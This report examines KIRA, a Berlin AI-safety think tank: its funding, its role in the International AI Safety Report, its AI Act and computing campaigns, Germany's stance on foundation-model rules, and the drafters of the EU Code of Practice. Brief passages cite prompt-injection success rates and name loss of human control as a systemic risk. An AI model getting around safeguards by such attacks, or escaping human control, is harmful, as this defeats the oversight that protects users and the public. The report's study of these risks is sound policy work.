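KIRA has described its aims in the same words in every register entry from January 2024 to June 2026. It wants to help politicians and the public understand modern AI and to encourage constructive debate about its opportunities and risks. It does research and public relations, holds workshops, and brings together people from science, politics, business and civil society. Its goal is a future in which advanced AI systems are "useful, safe and fair". The description does not mention extinction or catastrophe, and most digital-rights groups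 could agree with it.

### Donations and advocacy spending

Groups that lobby the Bundestag or the federal government disclose their finances in the Bundestag lobby register, but only in brackets of €10,000. The first three rows below come from KIRA's entries in the register, and the last two are derived from them.

| | March to December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations (€) | 70,001–80,000 | 140,001–150,000 | 170,001–180,000 |
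| Spending on advocacy (€) | 20,001–30,000 | 40,001–50,000 | 110,001–120,000 |
| Advocacy staff (FTE) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| Advocacy spending as a share of donations, using midpoints | 33% | 31% | 66% |
| Lowest and highest possible share | 25–43% | 27–36% | 61–71% |

Going by the midpoints of the brackets, KIRA spent about €25,000 on advocacy in 2023, equal to a third of the €75,000 or so it received in donations. In 2025 it spent about €115,000, equal to about two thirds of the €175,000 or so it received. The real amounts could be anywhere within the brackets, so the share for 2025 could be as low as 61% (€110,001 of €180,000) or as high as 71% (€120,000 of €170,001). The lowest possible share for 2025 is still well above the highest possible share for 2023, so the share rose.

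KIRA named both donations and business income as main sources of income for 2023 and 2024, but only donations for 2025. Advocacy's share of total income was therefore lower in the first two periods than its share of donations in the table, and it may have risen more steeply.

It is less clear that KIRA lobbied much more. In 2023 it reported two full-time equivalents and spending of about €25,000 over ten months, or €1,250 a month for each, far below a normal salary. Some of the work may have been unpaid, or KIRA may have counted staff differently at first. By 2025 it spent about €51,000 per full-time equivalent. Much of the extra money may therefore have gone into properly paying for work that people had previously done for little or no pay.

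Most of KIRA's money comes from very few donors. The GTR Foundation gave €30,001 to €40,000 in each of the first two periods and €110,001 to €120,000 in 2025, about two thirds of all donations that year. Reinhard Wiesemann, an individual, was the largest donor in 2024 with €50,001 to €60,000, and gave less in the other two periods. Joel Richard gave €40,001 to €50,000 in 2024, and the Mercator foundation gave €10,001 to €20,000 in 2025. KIRA only has to name donors who give more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total, so there may be smaller ones.

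KIRA calls itself independent. It reported no public grants above €10,000, and its named donors include neither AI companies nor the American funder Coefficient Giving. But if the GTR Foundation stopped giving, KIRA would probably have to cut staff.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report. Mindermann was scientific lead for the 2024 interim version and Privitera was lead writer, so someone from KIRA, then about a year old, held one of the two main posts.

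The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the first full edition, came out in January 2025. Privitera was again lead writer, and the other writers included Fox and Florian Tramèr of ETH.

The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had different lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Privitera advised Bengio during planning, from February to July 2025, and then became a consultant to the team. Fox was one of four core writers, and Leicht informally reviewed drafts. Maksym Andriushchenko from Tübingen led a chapter.

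More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they know about. The writers then combine the parts and send the full draft to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, a group of senior scientists, and representatives of companies and civil society. Antonio Krüger of DFKI is Germany's member of the panel. Reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation commented on the 2026 edition.

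The writers must consider these comments but can reject them. They have full discretion over the text, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. No government can veto any of it, though the British government's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat.

The report also makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts before there is good evidence about a risk may commit itself to measures that do not work, but the harm may occur while it waits for conclusive evidence. The report is meant to help by setting out what scientists know and where they disagree.

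Shorter updates appear between the yearly editions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which Fox also co-wrote, included developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

The contributor lists name both the people and their roles, which makes this the best-documented achievement of any group in this field so far, but they do not show which passages KIRA's staff wrote. It would also be wrong to treat the report as KIRA's view of AI, since dozens of people from other organizations wrote and reviewed it.

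Privitera and Fox help to write a report that makes no recommendations, but the lobby register also lists them as people who try to influence the German government. A reader might worry that they would choose evidence that suits their proposals, though the report's many reviewers, some from companies with the opposite interest, make that harder. KIRA benefits from the connection because a ministry is more likely to read a proposal from a co-author of an international scientific report than one from an unknown think tank.

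### From rules for AI models to computing capacity

KIRA's first campaign was about the EU's AI Act, the only project it listed in the Bundestag lobby register in April 2024. It asked for binding rules on general-purpose models, including duties to test them and disclose information about them. These duties would fall on developers rather than the businesses that use their models. Privitera wanted to limit the strict rules to the strongest models, according to an interview in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

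At that time Privitera spoke openly about extinction. In an essay for TIME shortly before the Bletchley summit, Bengio and Privitera warned of bioterrorism, automated cyberwar and "out-of-control AI threatening the existence of humanity". They suggested that governments track who uses the chips needed to train large models and let only certified laboratories train the next generation. They also thought a worldwide pause on some AI development might become necessary at some point. PauseAI's later demands go further, since it wants a ban now, but both include the idea of a licence for training.

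A year later, KIRA's public arguments were mostly about Germany's position in the world. Privitera and Leicht (2024) called AI a central aspect of economic and security policy in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*. In March 2025, Fox and Leicht (2025) argued for a German AI security institute on the same grounds in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*. They wrote that the United States and China were in a race and Germany was not even in the stadium, that rival states could use AI for military purposes, and that Germany could not count on its allies to share information about such threats in time. KIRA added the proposal to the lobby register nine days later.

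The third campaign, for more computing capacity, began when the digital ministry held a public consultation on data centres in September 2025. *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera, 2025) estimated how much capacity Germany would need by the end of 2028. KIRA's partner on the paper, the Munich economist Monika Schnitzer, chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government.

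They measured capacity in H100 equivalents, that is, in the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Germany had less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If companies and public bodies carried out every project they had announced, it would have between 175,000 and 250,000 H100 equivalents in three years. The study compares this with three possible strategies:

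| What Germany wants to do | H100 equivalents needed by the end of 2028 | Electrical power for the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some areas of business and government | 850,000 | 0.8 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas | 3,400,000 | 3.4 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas and train its own frontier models | 6,000,000 | 5.9 gigawatts |

Even the least ambitious strategy would need more than three times what the announced projects could deliver. A "gigafactory", a very large data centre of about 100,000 chips that the EU would help fund, would fall far short of filling the gap and would be at least 50 times smaller than the largest clusters announced elsewhere.

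These figures are uncertain. The international comparison relies on a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's supercomputer performance, and some of the announced clusters may never be built. The estimates of need depend on how quickly firms adopt AI, which nobody knows. Fox and colleagues admit the need is hard to calculate precisely, but think waiting would be riskier for Germany.

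Their argument for the third and most ambitious strategy is that Germany should prepare for several futures. If AI changes the world about as much as the internet did, the first two strategies could be enough, and the third, which costs more, might tie up money that Germany could use better elsewhere. If AI has an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution, but within a few years, a country without its own models might depend on foreign companies permanently. Only the third strategy protects Germany in that case. Arguments about catastrophic risk follow the same kind of reasoning, but they concern human extinction rather than economic decline.

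The study was one of many submissions to a consultation, so its effect is hard to judge. The German government now aims to at least double the country's data centre capacity by 2030. Industry associations had been asking for similar measures, and KIRA took the idea of a chancellery board to manage AI infrastructure from two of them.

Lobbyregister's *Ausbau von KI-Rechenkapazität* (2026) records that KIRA listed the project in the register only on 13 February 2026, almost five months after it sent the study to ministries and members of parliament. The register is therefore a better guide to KIRA's aims than to when it began lobbying for them.

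KIRA's staff turned from Germany to the whole of Europe in *Europe 2031*, the scenario that Fox later discussed with AI Safety Berlin. It appeared on 11 June 2026 and is about 18,000 words long, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The main character works at the European Commission and cannot persuade her bosses to take AI more seriously. Risks from AI that Europe cannot address are one of several bad consequences in the story. Fox and the other co-authors wrote that Leicht's advice had "heavily shaped the final storyline", and they thanked Privitera for help and feedback.

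### A change of aim or of argument?

On the security institute, KIRA seems mainly to have changed its argument. An institute that tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack is equally useful to a government worried about Russia or China and to someone worried about human extinction, but national security is easier to raise with a German minister than extinction. KIRA also lost an obvious target for its earlier campaign when the AI Act became law.

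The change in position on computing capacity is harder to explain this way. In 2023 Privitera wanted governments to monitor large computing clusters and license the laboratories that train on them. Two years later KIRA asked the German government to help build such clusters, and the study's six main recommendations did not include licensing for training. If Germany trained its own frontier models, it would add a competitor to the race that safety researchers often blame for hasty releases.

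One reply to this is that the 2023 essay already named progress as one of three values, along with safety and democratic participation, and recommended investment in beneficial uses of AI. Another is that a country with no large data centres may have little say when others negotiate about safety. A third is that a stolen model is dangerous whatever the reason for building the data centre, and one of the study's six recommendations is to protect data centres against theft and sabotage, in sensitive cases at Security Level 5, the standard that the SL5 Task Force works on.

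Still, someone who cared only about catastrophic risk would be unlikely to make cheaper electricity for data centres a priority. KIRA has most likely added an aim alongside safety, which is to make Germany and Europe strong enough to have influence over AI. Its official description is broad enough to cover both. Money is a less likely explanation for the change. The lobby register shows that donations rose during that time, but the two largest donors of 2025 had both supported KIRA since 2023, when it was campaigning for rules.

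### The objection about present harms

Many digital-rights groups think that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The Berlin organization AlgorithmWatch published a detailed version of this objection, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, in September 2025. In it, Müller and Spielkamp write that they take long-term risks seriously but reject how effective altruists and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, decide what matters most.

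Müller and Spielkamp object partly to multiplying small probabilities by enormous numbers. Longtermists also count all future generations, so for them even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs almost any harm to people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp think the probability in this calculation is guesswork hidden behind exact-looking numbers.

They also argue that the method is less neutral than its goal of preventing extinction, which hardly anyone opposes, makes it look. The calculation tends to leave out violations of dignity or rights because they have no obvious numerical value. It also tends to leave out slower routes to disaster. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy until states can no longer cooperate against any serious threat.

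The last part is about money and power. A company can look responsible by studying the dangers of a future superintelligence without hurting its present business, while a rule against discriminatory software might lose it customers. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy had spent $336 million on AI safety research. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) likewise complained that fear of a rogue superintelligence increasingly influenced how decision makers saw AI.

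Privitera had answered an earlier form of the objection in the 2023 essay with Bengio. Privitera and Bengio thought that the two sides disagreed less than they believed, and that many measures would serve both. For example, outside testers could check a new model for dangerous abilities and, at the same time, for bias and privacy violations. Organizers of a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction also responded in TIME to the suspicion that such warnings were an industry ploy. They said that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

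Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could in theory help each other, but they deny that this is possible while one side's method always ranks extinction first. Their objection therefore applies to KIRA only if KIRA argues this way, and its recent papers do not base their arguments on future generations. A cyberattack on a hospital would harm people alive now, so a government has reason to prevent it even if it gives no special weight to the distant future. The philosophical part of the objection is much stronger against some American and British longtermists than against KIRA.

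The part about attention is harder to dismiss. Fox and Leicht wrote that a German institute should not study the social effects of AI in general. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is also narrower than the first edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out to focus on risks from frontier AI, and noted that a United Nations panel would consider the broader questions. They kept some harms that people already suffer, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent.

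A narrow remit does not by itself take anything away from other work, and a security institute can leave discrimination to other authorities. The objection would be right if ministries had moved money or staff from present harms to catastrophic risk, or had given safety groups the consultation seats that used to go to digital-rights groups. The OECD had found those seats scarce, so this could happen. But an organization with two or three lobbyists is unlikely to have displaced much, and KIRA's demands for the AI Act would have made developers disclose and test more, which also helps people who investigate bias.

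By 2025 AlgorithmWatch and KIRA disagreed most sharply over data centres. AlgorithmWatch investigates how data centres affect the places where companies build them, including their use of water. KIRA wants special zones in which a data centre would count as approved if the authority did not object within a fixed period, for example three to six months. Outside these zones, it suggests that authorities carry out the environmental assessment and the building permit procedure at the same time. Residents who worry about their water supply would have less time to object, and this complaint does not depend on whether AI poses an extinction risk.

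## Germany's dispute over foundation models in the AI Act, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy nearly caused the AI Act to fail because they opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. The EU agreed on such rules a month later, and Germany voted for them in February 2024. Two Berlin think tanks, KIRA and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, had argued for binding rules, so the result looks like a success for them. There is fairly good evidence of why Germany opposed the rules, but very little of why it later accepted them.

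### A draft without foundation models

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended use. Software for ranking job applicants was high-risk and would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. Foundation models did not fit this scheme, because their developers cannot know whether a customer will use them to rank applicants or filter spam. According to *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI website, such models were still niche when officials prepared the draft in 2019 and 2020.

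The member states agreed on their position in December 2022, a few days after the release of ChatGPT. Their text covered general-purpose AI, but they left the Commission to decide later which of the high-risk requirements would apply to it. The vote was unanimous, as the German government noted in a written reply to the Left party (Bundesregierung, 2023). Germany added a statement that the text could still be improved.

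Parliament's version of June 2023 went much further. It would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, document their models, and enter them in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. These duties would have applied regardless of a model's size or how customers used it.

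That month 163 people, most of them company heads and founders, signed an open letter against Parliament's version. They included the chief executives of Siemens and Deutsche Telekom, the founders of the French AI company Mistral, and DFKI's head, Antonio Krüger. The signatories expected innovative companies and investors to leave Europe if the law heavily regulated foundation models regardless of their use. But they agreed that safety tests before release were worth considering. They wanted the law to contain only general principles, which a specialized EU body of experts would apply and keep up to date.

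In August the German government told the Left party that it opposed classing all generative AI as high-risk. It said new requirements should be proportionate and should not discourage anyone from developing such systems in Europe, but it was still reviewing what those requirements should be.

### The deadlock of November 2023

In October, Spain, which chaired the Council's negotiations, proposed a compromise with transparency duties for all foundation models, additional duties for "very capable" ones, and a third tier for general-purpose systems with very many users. The German developers Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic responded jointly with an umbrella group of AI associations in European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that the negotiators nevertheless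 seemed close to agreement by the end of October.

The talks broke down on 9 and 10 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Germany, France and Italy turned against any regulation of foundation models at a meeting of a technical committee of the Council, and Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, described the walkout in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, and said he would have given the law at most a 10 percent chance at that moment.

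On 8 November 2023, the Bundestag's digital committee debated a motion from the Left to class all foundation models as high-risk, and every other party that spoke opposed it. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) also records differences within the governing coalition. The Social Democrats (SPD) wanted developers to disclose their use of copyrighted data, the Greens wanted a balanced and flexible solution for foundation models, and the liberal FDP warned that the Left's plan would end foundation model development in Europe.

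A week later Anna Christmann of the economics ministry, which led on the AI Act together with the justice ministry, explained the government's position to the same committee. The government wanted the law to treat the development of models separately from their use. Developers would have to provide some transparency and general information, and the core of the law would apply to uses. Joana Cotar, a member without a party group, then asked about Yoshua Bengio's accusation that Germany and France were torpedoing the talks to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Christmann replied that the government wanted the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe and had no other position.

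The three countries then wrote an informal paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Governments would create penalties only after companies had systematically broken the codes and someone had analysed the failures, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would also have to write model cards, short public descriptions of their models. An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

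### Where the danger lies

The two sides disagreed most about whether a model can be dangerous before anyone has decided what to use it for. The three governments wrote in their paper, as quoted by TechInformed, that the risks lay in the uses of AI and not in the technology. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, agreed and added that a developer can neither foresee nor fully prevent what other companies' products will do.

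In July 2023, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung had published the most detailed German case for the opposite view. In *Governing General Purpose AI*, Maham and Küspert (2023) began by observing that nobody knows how to make these models reliably behave as intended. Thousands of products may be built on one model and inherit its faults. If a model gives wrong medical answers, a hospital can stop using it, but usually only the developer can fix the model for everyone else.

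Maham and Küspert sorted nine risks into three groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | Discrimination; misinformation and privacy violations; accidents |
| Misuse | Cybercrime; biological weapons; political manipulation and surveillance |
| Systemic risks | Concentration of economic power; spread of one set of values; changes too fast for society to adapt |

They mentioned catastrophic and even existential risks under accidents, but gave just as much space to discrimination. As a result, people who disagreed about the risk of extinction could accept their case for direct rules.

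The arguments about misuse are the hardest to answer for those who want to regulate only high-risk uses. Such a law can regulate a hospital or an employer, but someone who asks a chatbot for help making a virus will not register that use as high-risk. The developer is the only company that can test for this kind of misuse beforehand.

### Who should pay for compliance

Industry's other main argument was economic. Bitkom warned that Europe might sideline itself in one of the most exciting areas of AI and drive companies and experts abroad. It cited the EU's data protection law, which still caused legal uncertainty after five years. Table.Media reported on 17 November that the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose separate tiers for foundation models.

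Germany had the interests of a domestic company, Aleph Alpha, to consider. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), published in Fortune, describes the government as an enthusiastic champion of the company, which had received money from SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral who had been France's digital minister until 2022, led Mistral's lobbying.

But if a developer does not document a model, a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on it must find out for itself whether the model discriminates, and may be liable if it gets this wrong. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, accused the three governments of shifting compliance costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of such firms.

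Part of the industry shared this worry. The German AI Association (2023) represented more than 400 mostly small companies, some of which developed foundation models, though many more used them. It agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on uses, and it opposed tiers based on computing power. But it wanted a clear list of minimum duties for developers, so that their customers would get enough documentation to comply with the law. This demand is hard to reconcile with purely voluntary codes, and it suggests that interests within the industry differed.

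Daniel Privitera of KIRA told Table.Media on 24 November that letting developers in the United States write their own rules would harm Europe. KIRA's proposal to limit the strict rules to the strongest models would have placed little burden on Aleph Alpha, since it was not training models of that size.

The proposal requires a way to identify the strongest models. Bitkom objected that size is not a measure of risk, and the German AI Association called classifying models by computing power impractical and inflexible. Both objections had some merit, as the worked example below shows.

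### Whether companies would keep their own rules

Critics also doubted that self-regulation would work. Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, Table.Media reported on 30 November. They have a practical reason to want binding duties, because they may have to find out who is responsible when a chatbot reveals personal data it was trained on.

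Axel Voss, a business-friendly conservative, also rejected the three governments' proposal. He thought even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for.

In late November the campaign group ControlAI published a YouGov poll in which more than two thirds of respondents in Germany, France, Italy and Spain supported regulating foundation models. The poll is weak evidence of what voters wanted from this law, because a campaign group paid for it and many respondents had probably never heard the term "foundation models".

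### Who paid Stiftung Neue Verantwortung

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung has since renamed itself interface. Unlike KIRA, it works on many technology subjects and has a wide range of funders. Its 2024 income was about €1.86 million, with 72 percent from charitable foundations and 19 percent from public grants, according to its *Financial Transparency*. The five largest funders were the Hewlett Foundation, Luminate, the federal commissioner for culture and media, the Mercator foundation and Coefficient Giving.

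Coefficient Giving gave €219,000, about 8 percent of the total that interface lists by funder. The listed sums add up to about €2.7 million, more than the year's income, perhaps because some grants cover several years. Companies gave very little, and interface says that no funder may influence its topics or positions. The figures are for the year after Maham and Küspert's paper, so they do not show who paid for it. Küspert's profile at the Mercator Kolleg, a fellowship programme, lists earlier work on responsible AI at the Boston Consulting Group, a more common background for a Berlin policy expert than effective altruism.

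### The December agreement and Germany's vote

The Commission offered a compromise in late November. It avoided the term "foundation model" but would have required developers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. On 1 December the Council was still divided between Spain's two-tier proposal and the self-regulation that Germany, France and Italy wanted, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023).

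The final negotiations began on 6 December, and negotiators provisionally settled the part about general-purpose AI by early the next morning. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that police use of AI held up the rest. The negotiators finished on 8 December, after more than 37 hours. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but most developers faced much lighter duties than under Parliament's version.

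The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought the emerging deal placed too few requirements on models below the level of GPT-4. At a press briefing of the Science Media Center (2023), he called for duties on cybersecurity, content moderation and safety for these models too. Hacker had also signed the business leaders' letter in June, so not everyone who opposed Parliament's version was against binding rules.

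Germany could still have voted against the result. In January it and France pressed for looser requirements, including for the most powerful models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The SPD and the Greens supported the compromise, but the FDP opposed it, especially Volker Wissing's digital ministry. The Chancellery intervened, and other countries waited for Berlin to decide, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). Wissing dropped his opposition on 30 January, Table.Media reported the same day. On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

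### What the law requires

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It divides general-purpose AI (GPAI) models into two groups:

| Every GPAI model | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Tests of the model, including deliberate attacks on it |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks |
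| A policy for respecting copyright | Reports of serious incidents |
| A public summary of the training content | Protection of the model against theft and other attacks |

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in the left column unless their models carry systemic risk. The law's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 110*). The term is therefore much broader in the law than in Maham and Küspert's table, which puts accidents and biological weapons in other groups. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) summed up the change from the 2021 draft as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk.

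The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A developer that crosses this threshold, or knows that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough or widely used.

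### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used for training can make a rough estimate. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training. The text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

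training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens to train it. The estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

almost four times the threshold. With the same amount of text, the version with 70 billion parameters comes to about 6.6 × 10^24, or two thirds of the threshold. Meta would owe the extra duties for the first model but, unless the Commission decided otherwise, only the basic ones for the second.

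DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows why Bitkom distrusted size as a measure. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The Chinese company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. V3 still did about as well as the largest Llama 3.1 model on many tests.

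The formula also leaves out some computing that the Act counts. Developers often use other models to generate training data, or train a finished model further, and this computing counts if it is meant to improve the model before release. A model that the formula puts slightly below the threshold may therefore legally exceed it.

Still, a regulator can estimate computing power before a model is finished, which is impossible for most measures of danger. Computing power works reasonably well as a first filter, provided that the Commission uses its authority to add capable models that need less of it.

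### What applies in late 2026

The duties for GPAI models have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Germany has not added any duties, and its implementing law covers only administration and enforcement, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*. They mainly concerned the rules for high-risk uses, which the Commission wanted to delay beyond their planned start in August 2026. The proposal did not change the threshold or the two lists of duties. Talks on it stalled for a time in 2026, partly over how to treat industrial products that other EU laws already cover. IAPP's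 *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted lighter rules for industrial AI. German governments have thus continued to ask for less regulation, but now for machines and factories rather than foundation models.

### Did Germany have the deciding vote?

In November 2023, Germany belonged to the group of countries that opposed the AI Act's proposed rules on foundation models, so calling it the "swing vote" would be misleading. France seems to have led that group. Euractiv described French opposition that Germany and Italy then supported, and Briganti (2024) also named France as the leader of the discontent after the December deal, but the IAPP account describes France and Germany as leading together.

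In January 2024, Germany's position could decide whether the Council blocked the AI Act. To block a law, at least four governments with more than 35 percent of the EU's population must withhold their support. Germany had about 19 percent, France 15 and Italy 13. Brussels Signal's *Germany endorses AI Act but not all think it's so smart* (2024) also counted Austria, with 2 percent, among the opponents. Together the four had 49 percent, enough to block the law. Without Germany, the other three had only 30 percent and would have needed another country about the size of Poland.

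But France's vote was almost as important as Germany's. Without France, the governments of Germany, Italy and Austria represented about 34 percent of the EU's population, just short of a blocking minority, and one more small country would have been enough. The final vote was unanimous, so the majority did not depend on any single government. Still, Germany's agreement probably ended any realistic chance of blocking the law, and the other governments evidently thought it important enough to wait for.

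### Did safety groups change Germany's mind?

The German position changed twice. Between August and November 2023 the government went from undecided to opposing binding rules, although KIRA and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung wanted them. There is better evidence that business influenced this change. Christmann's answer to the Bundestag shows that one aim of the policy was to help European developers, but not that Aleph Alpha's lobbying caused it.

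Safety groups might claim credit for the second change, from opposing the rules to voting for them. Some of their arguments certainly reached Berlin. Bengio's criticism came up in a Bundestag committee, and AI experts wrote to the government on 28 November that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure". The final law also resembles KIRA's proposal in placing duties on developers and applying strict rules only to the strongest models.

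The resemblance is weak evidence, however, because several others had asked for something similar. The Future Society, an international AI governance organization, had published a detailed plan for tiers in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* in September 2023, and Spain had proposed tiers in October. Even the business leaders' letter had asked for an expert EU body to apply general principles, which is partly how the Act now works. The tiers could have come from any of these sources, or from officials who needed a compromise between Parliament and three large member states.

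Much bigger organizations also pressed the German government. In late January, the associations of Germany's creative industries sent it an open letter about the Act. By their account, the sector employed more than a million people, and creative businesses generally wanted developers to disclose their training data. The SPD and the Greens already supported the compromise, so the FDP was the last obstacle. Wissing may have given way because of the Chancellery, the coalition partners, the creative industries or the risk of leaving Germany isolated in the Council.

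KIRA and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung took part in the debate, and the outcome was close to what they wanted. To show that they changed Germany's vote, they would need evidence such as a dated ministry draft that adopted their arguments or an official's account of why Wissing gave in.

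## German and Austrian experts in the EU Code of Practice

Five of the thirteen experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice were German or Austrian. The Code sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Four of the five worked on the chapter about systemic risk, which covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The public record shows their roles but not who wrote which passage.

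### Why the law needed a code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests to use or how much risk is acceptable. A developer could run a few easy tests and argue that it had complied. Official technical standards should eventually fill in these details, but they take years to write, and the duties applied from August 2025. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to cover the period until the standards are ready.

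The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose AI models, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

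The European Commission's AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. They joined four working groups, whose independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment on each draft at meetings or in writing within two weeks.

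The first draft came out on 14 November and the second on 19 December, as the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records. The chairs had about three weeks after comments closed to read them and rewrite the text. A third draft followed in March. The Commission had planned to present the final version in April 2025 but published it on 10 July.

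### The German-speaking chairs

IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces the Commission's list of chairs and vice-chairs, with their nationalities and posts at the time:

| Expert | Nationality | Role | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Austrian | Chair, risk identification and assessment | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
| Alexander Zacherl | German | Vice-chair, risk identification and assessment | Independent systems designer |
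| Daniel Privitera | Italian and German | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | Head of KIRA, Berlin |
| Anka Reuel | German | Vice-chair, companies' internal risk management | Doctoral candidate, Stanford University |
| Alexander Peukert | German | Co-chair, responsible for copyright | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt |

Samwald, Privitera and Peukert worked in their home countries, while Reuel worked in California and had a fellowship at Harvard. Zacherl had previously worked in Britain, first at DeepMind and then at the government's AI safety institute, where he helped build the team that tests how well models act on their own. Germany had no equivalent institute until 2026.

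Germany had four of the thirteen experts, and no other country had more than two. But the AI Office chose the experts partly for their independence, and they did not represent their governments. Privitera's independence is open to question, since KIRA had campaigned a year earlier for binding duties on the strongest models. But he led the working group with Yoshua Bengio and a former adviser to the British government, so he could not have written KIRA's wishes into the text on his own.

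The German government had its own access to the drafters. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* shows a discussion with the economics ministry in March 2025 and another with the federal government about the final version on 25 June, two weeks before publication. Italy and Finland had similar meetings on 27 June. The list does not show what any of the governments asked for.

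### One risk, from identification to incident report

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text of the chapter that Samwald, Zacherl, Privitera and Reuel worked on. A developer has to go through the chapter's steps for every systemic risk. The example below follows a company that wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. The test scores are invented, because the Code leaves such numbers to the company.

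The company must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision makers. It must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. For cyberattacks, it writes down how the harm could happen, for example how criminals with little skill could use the model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records.

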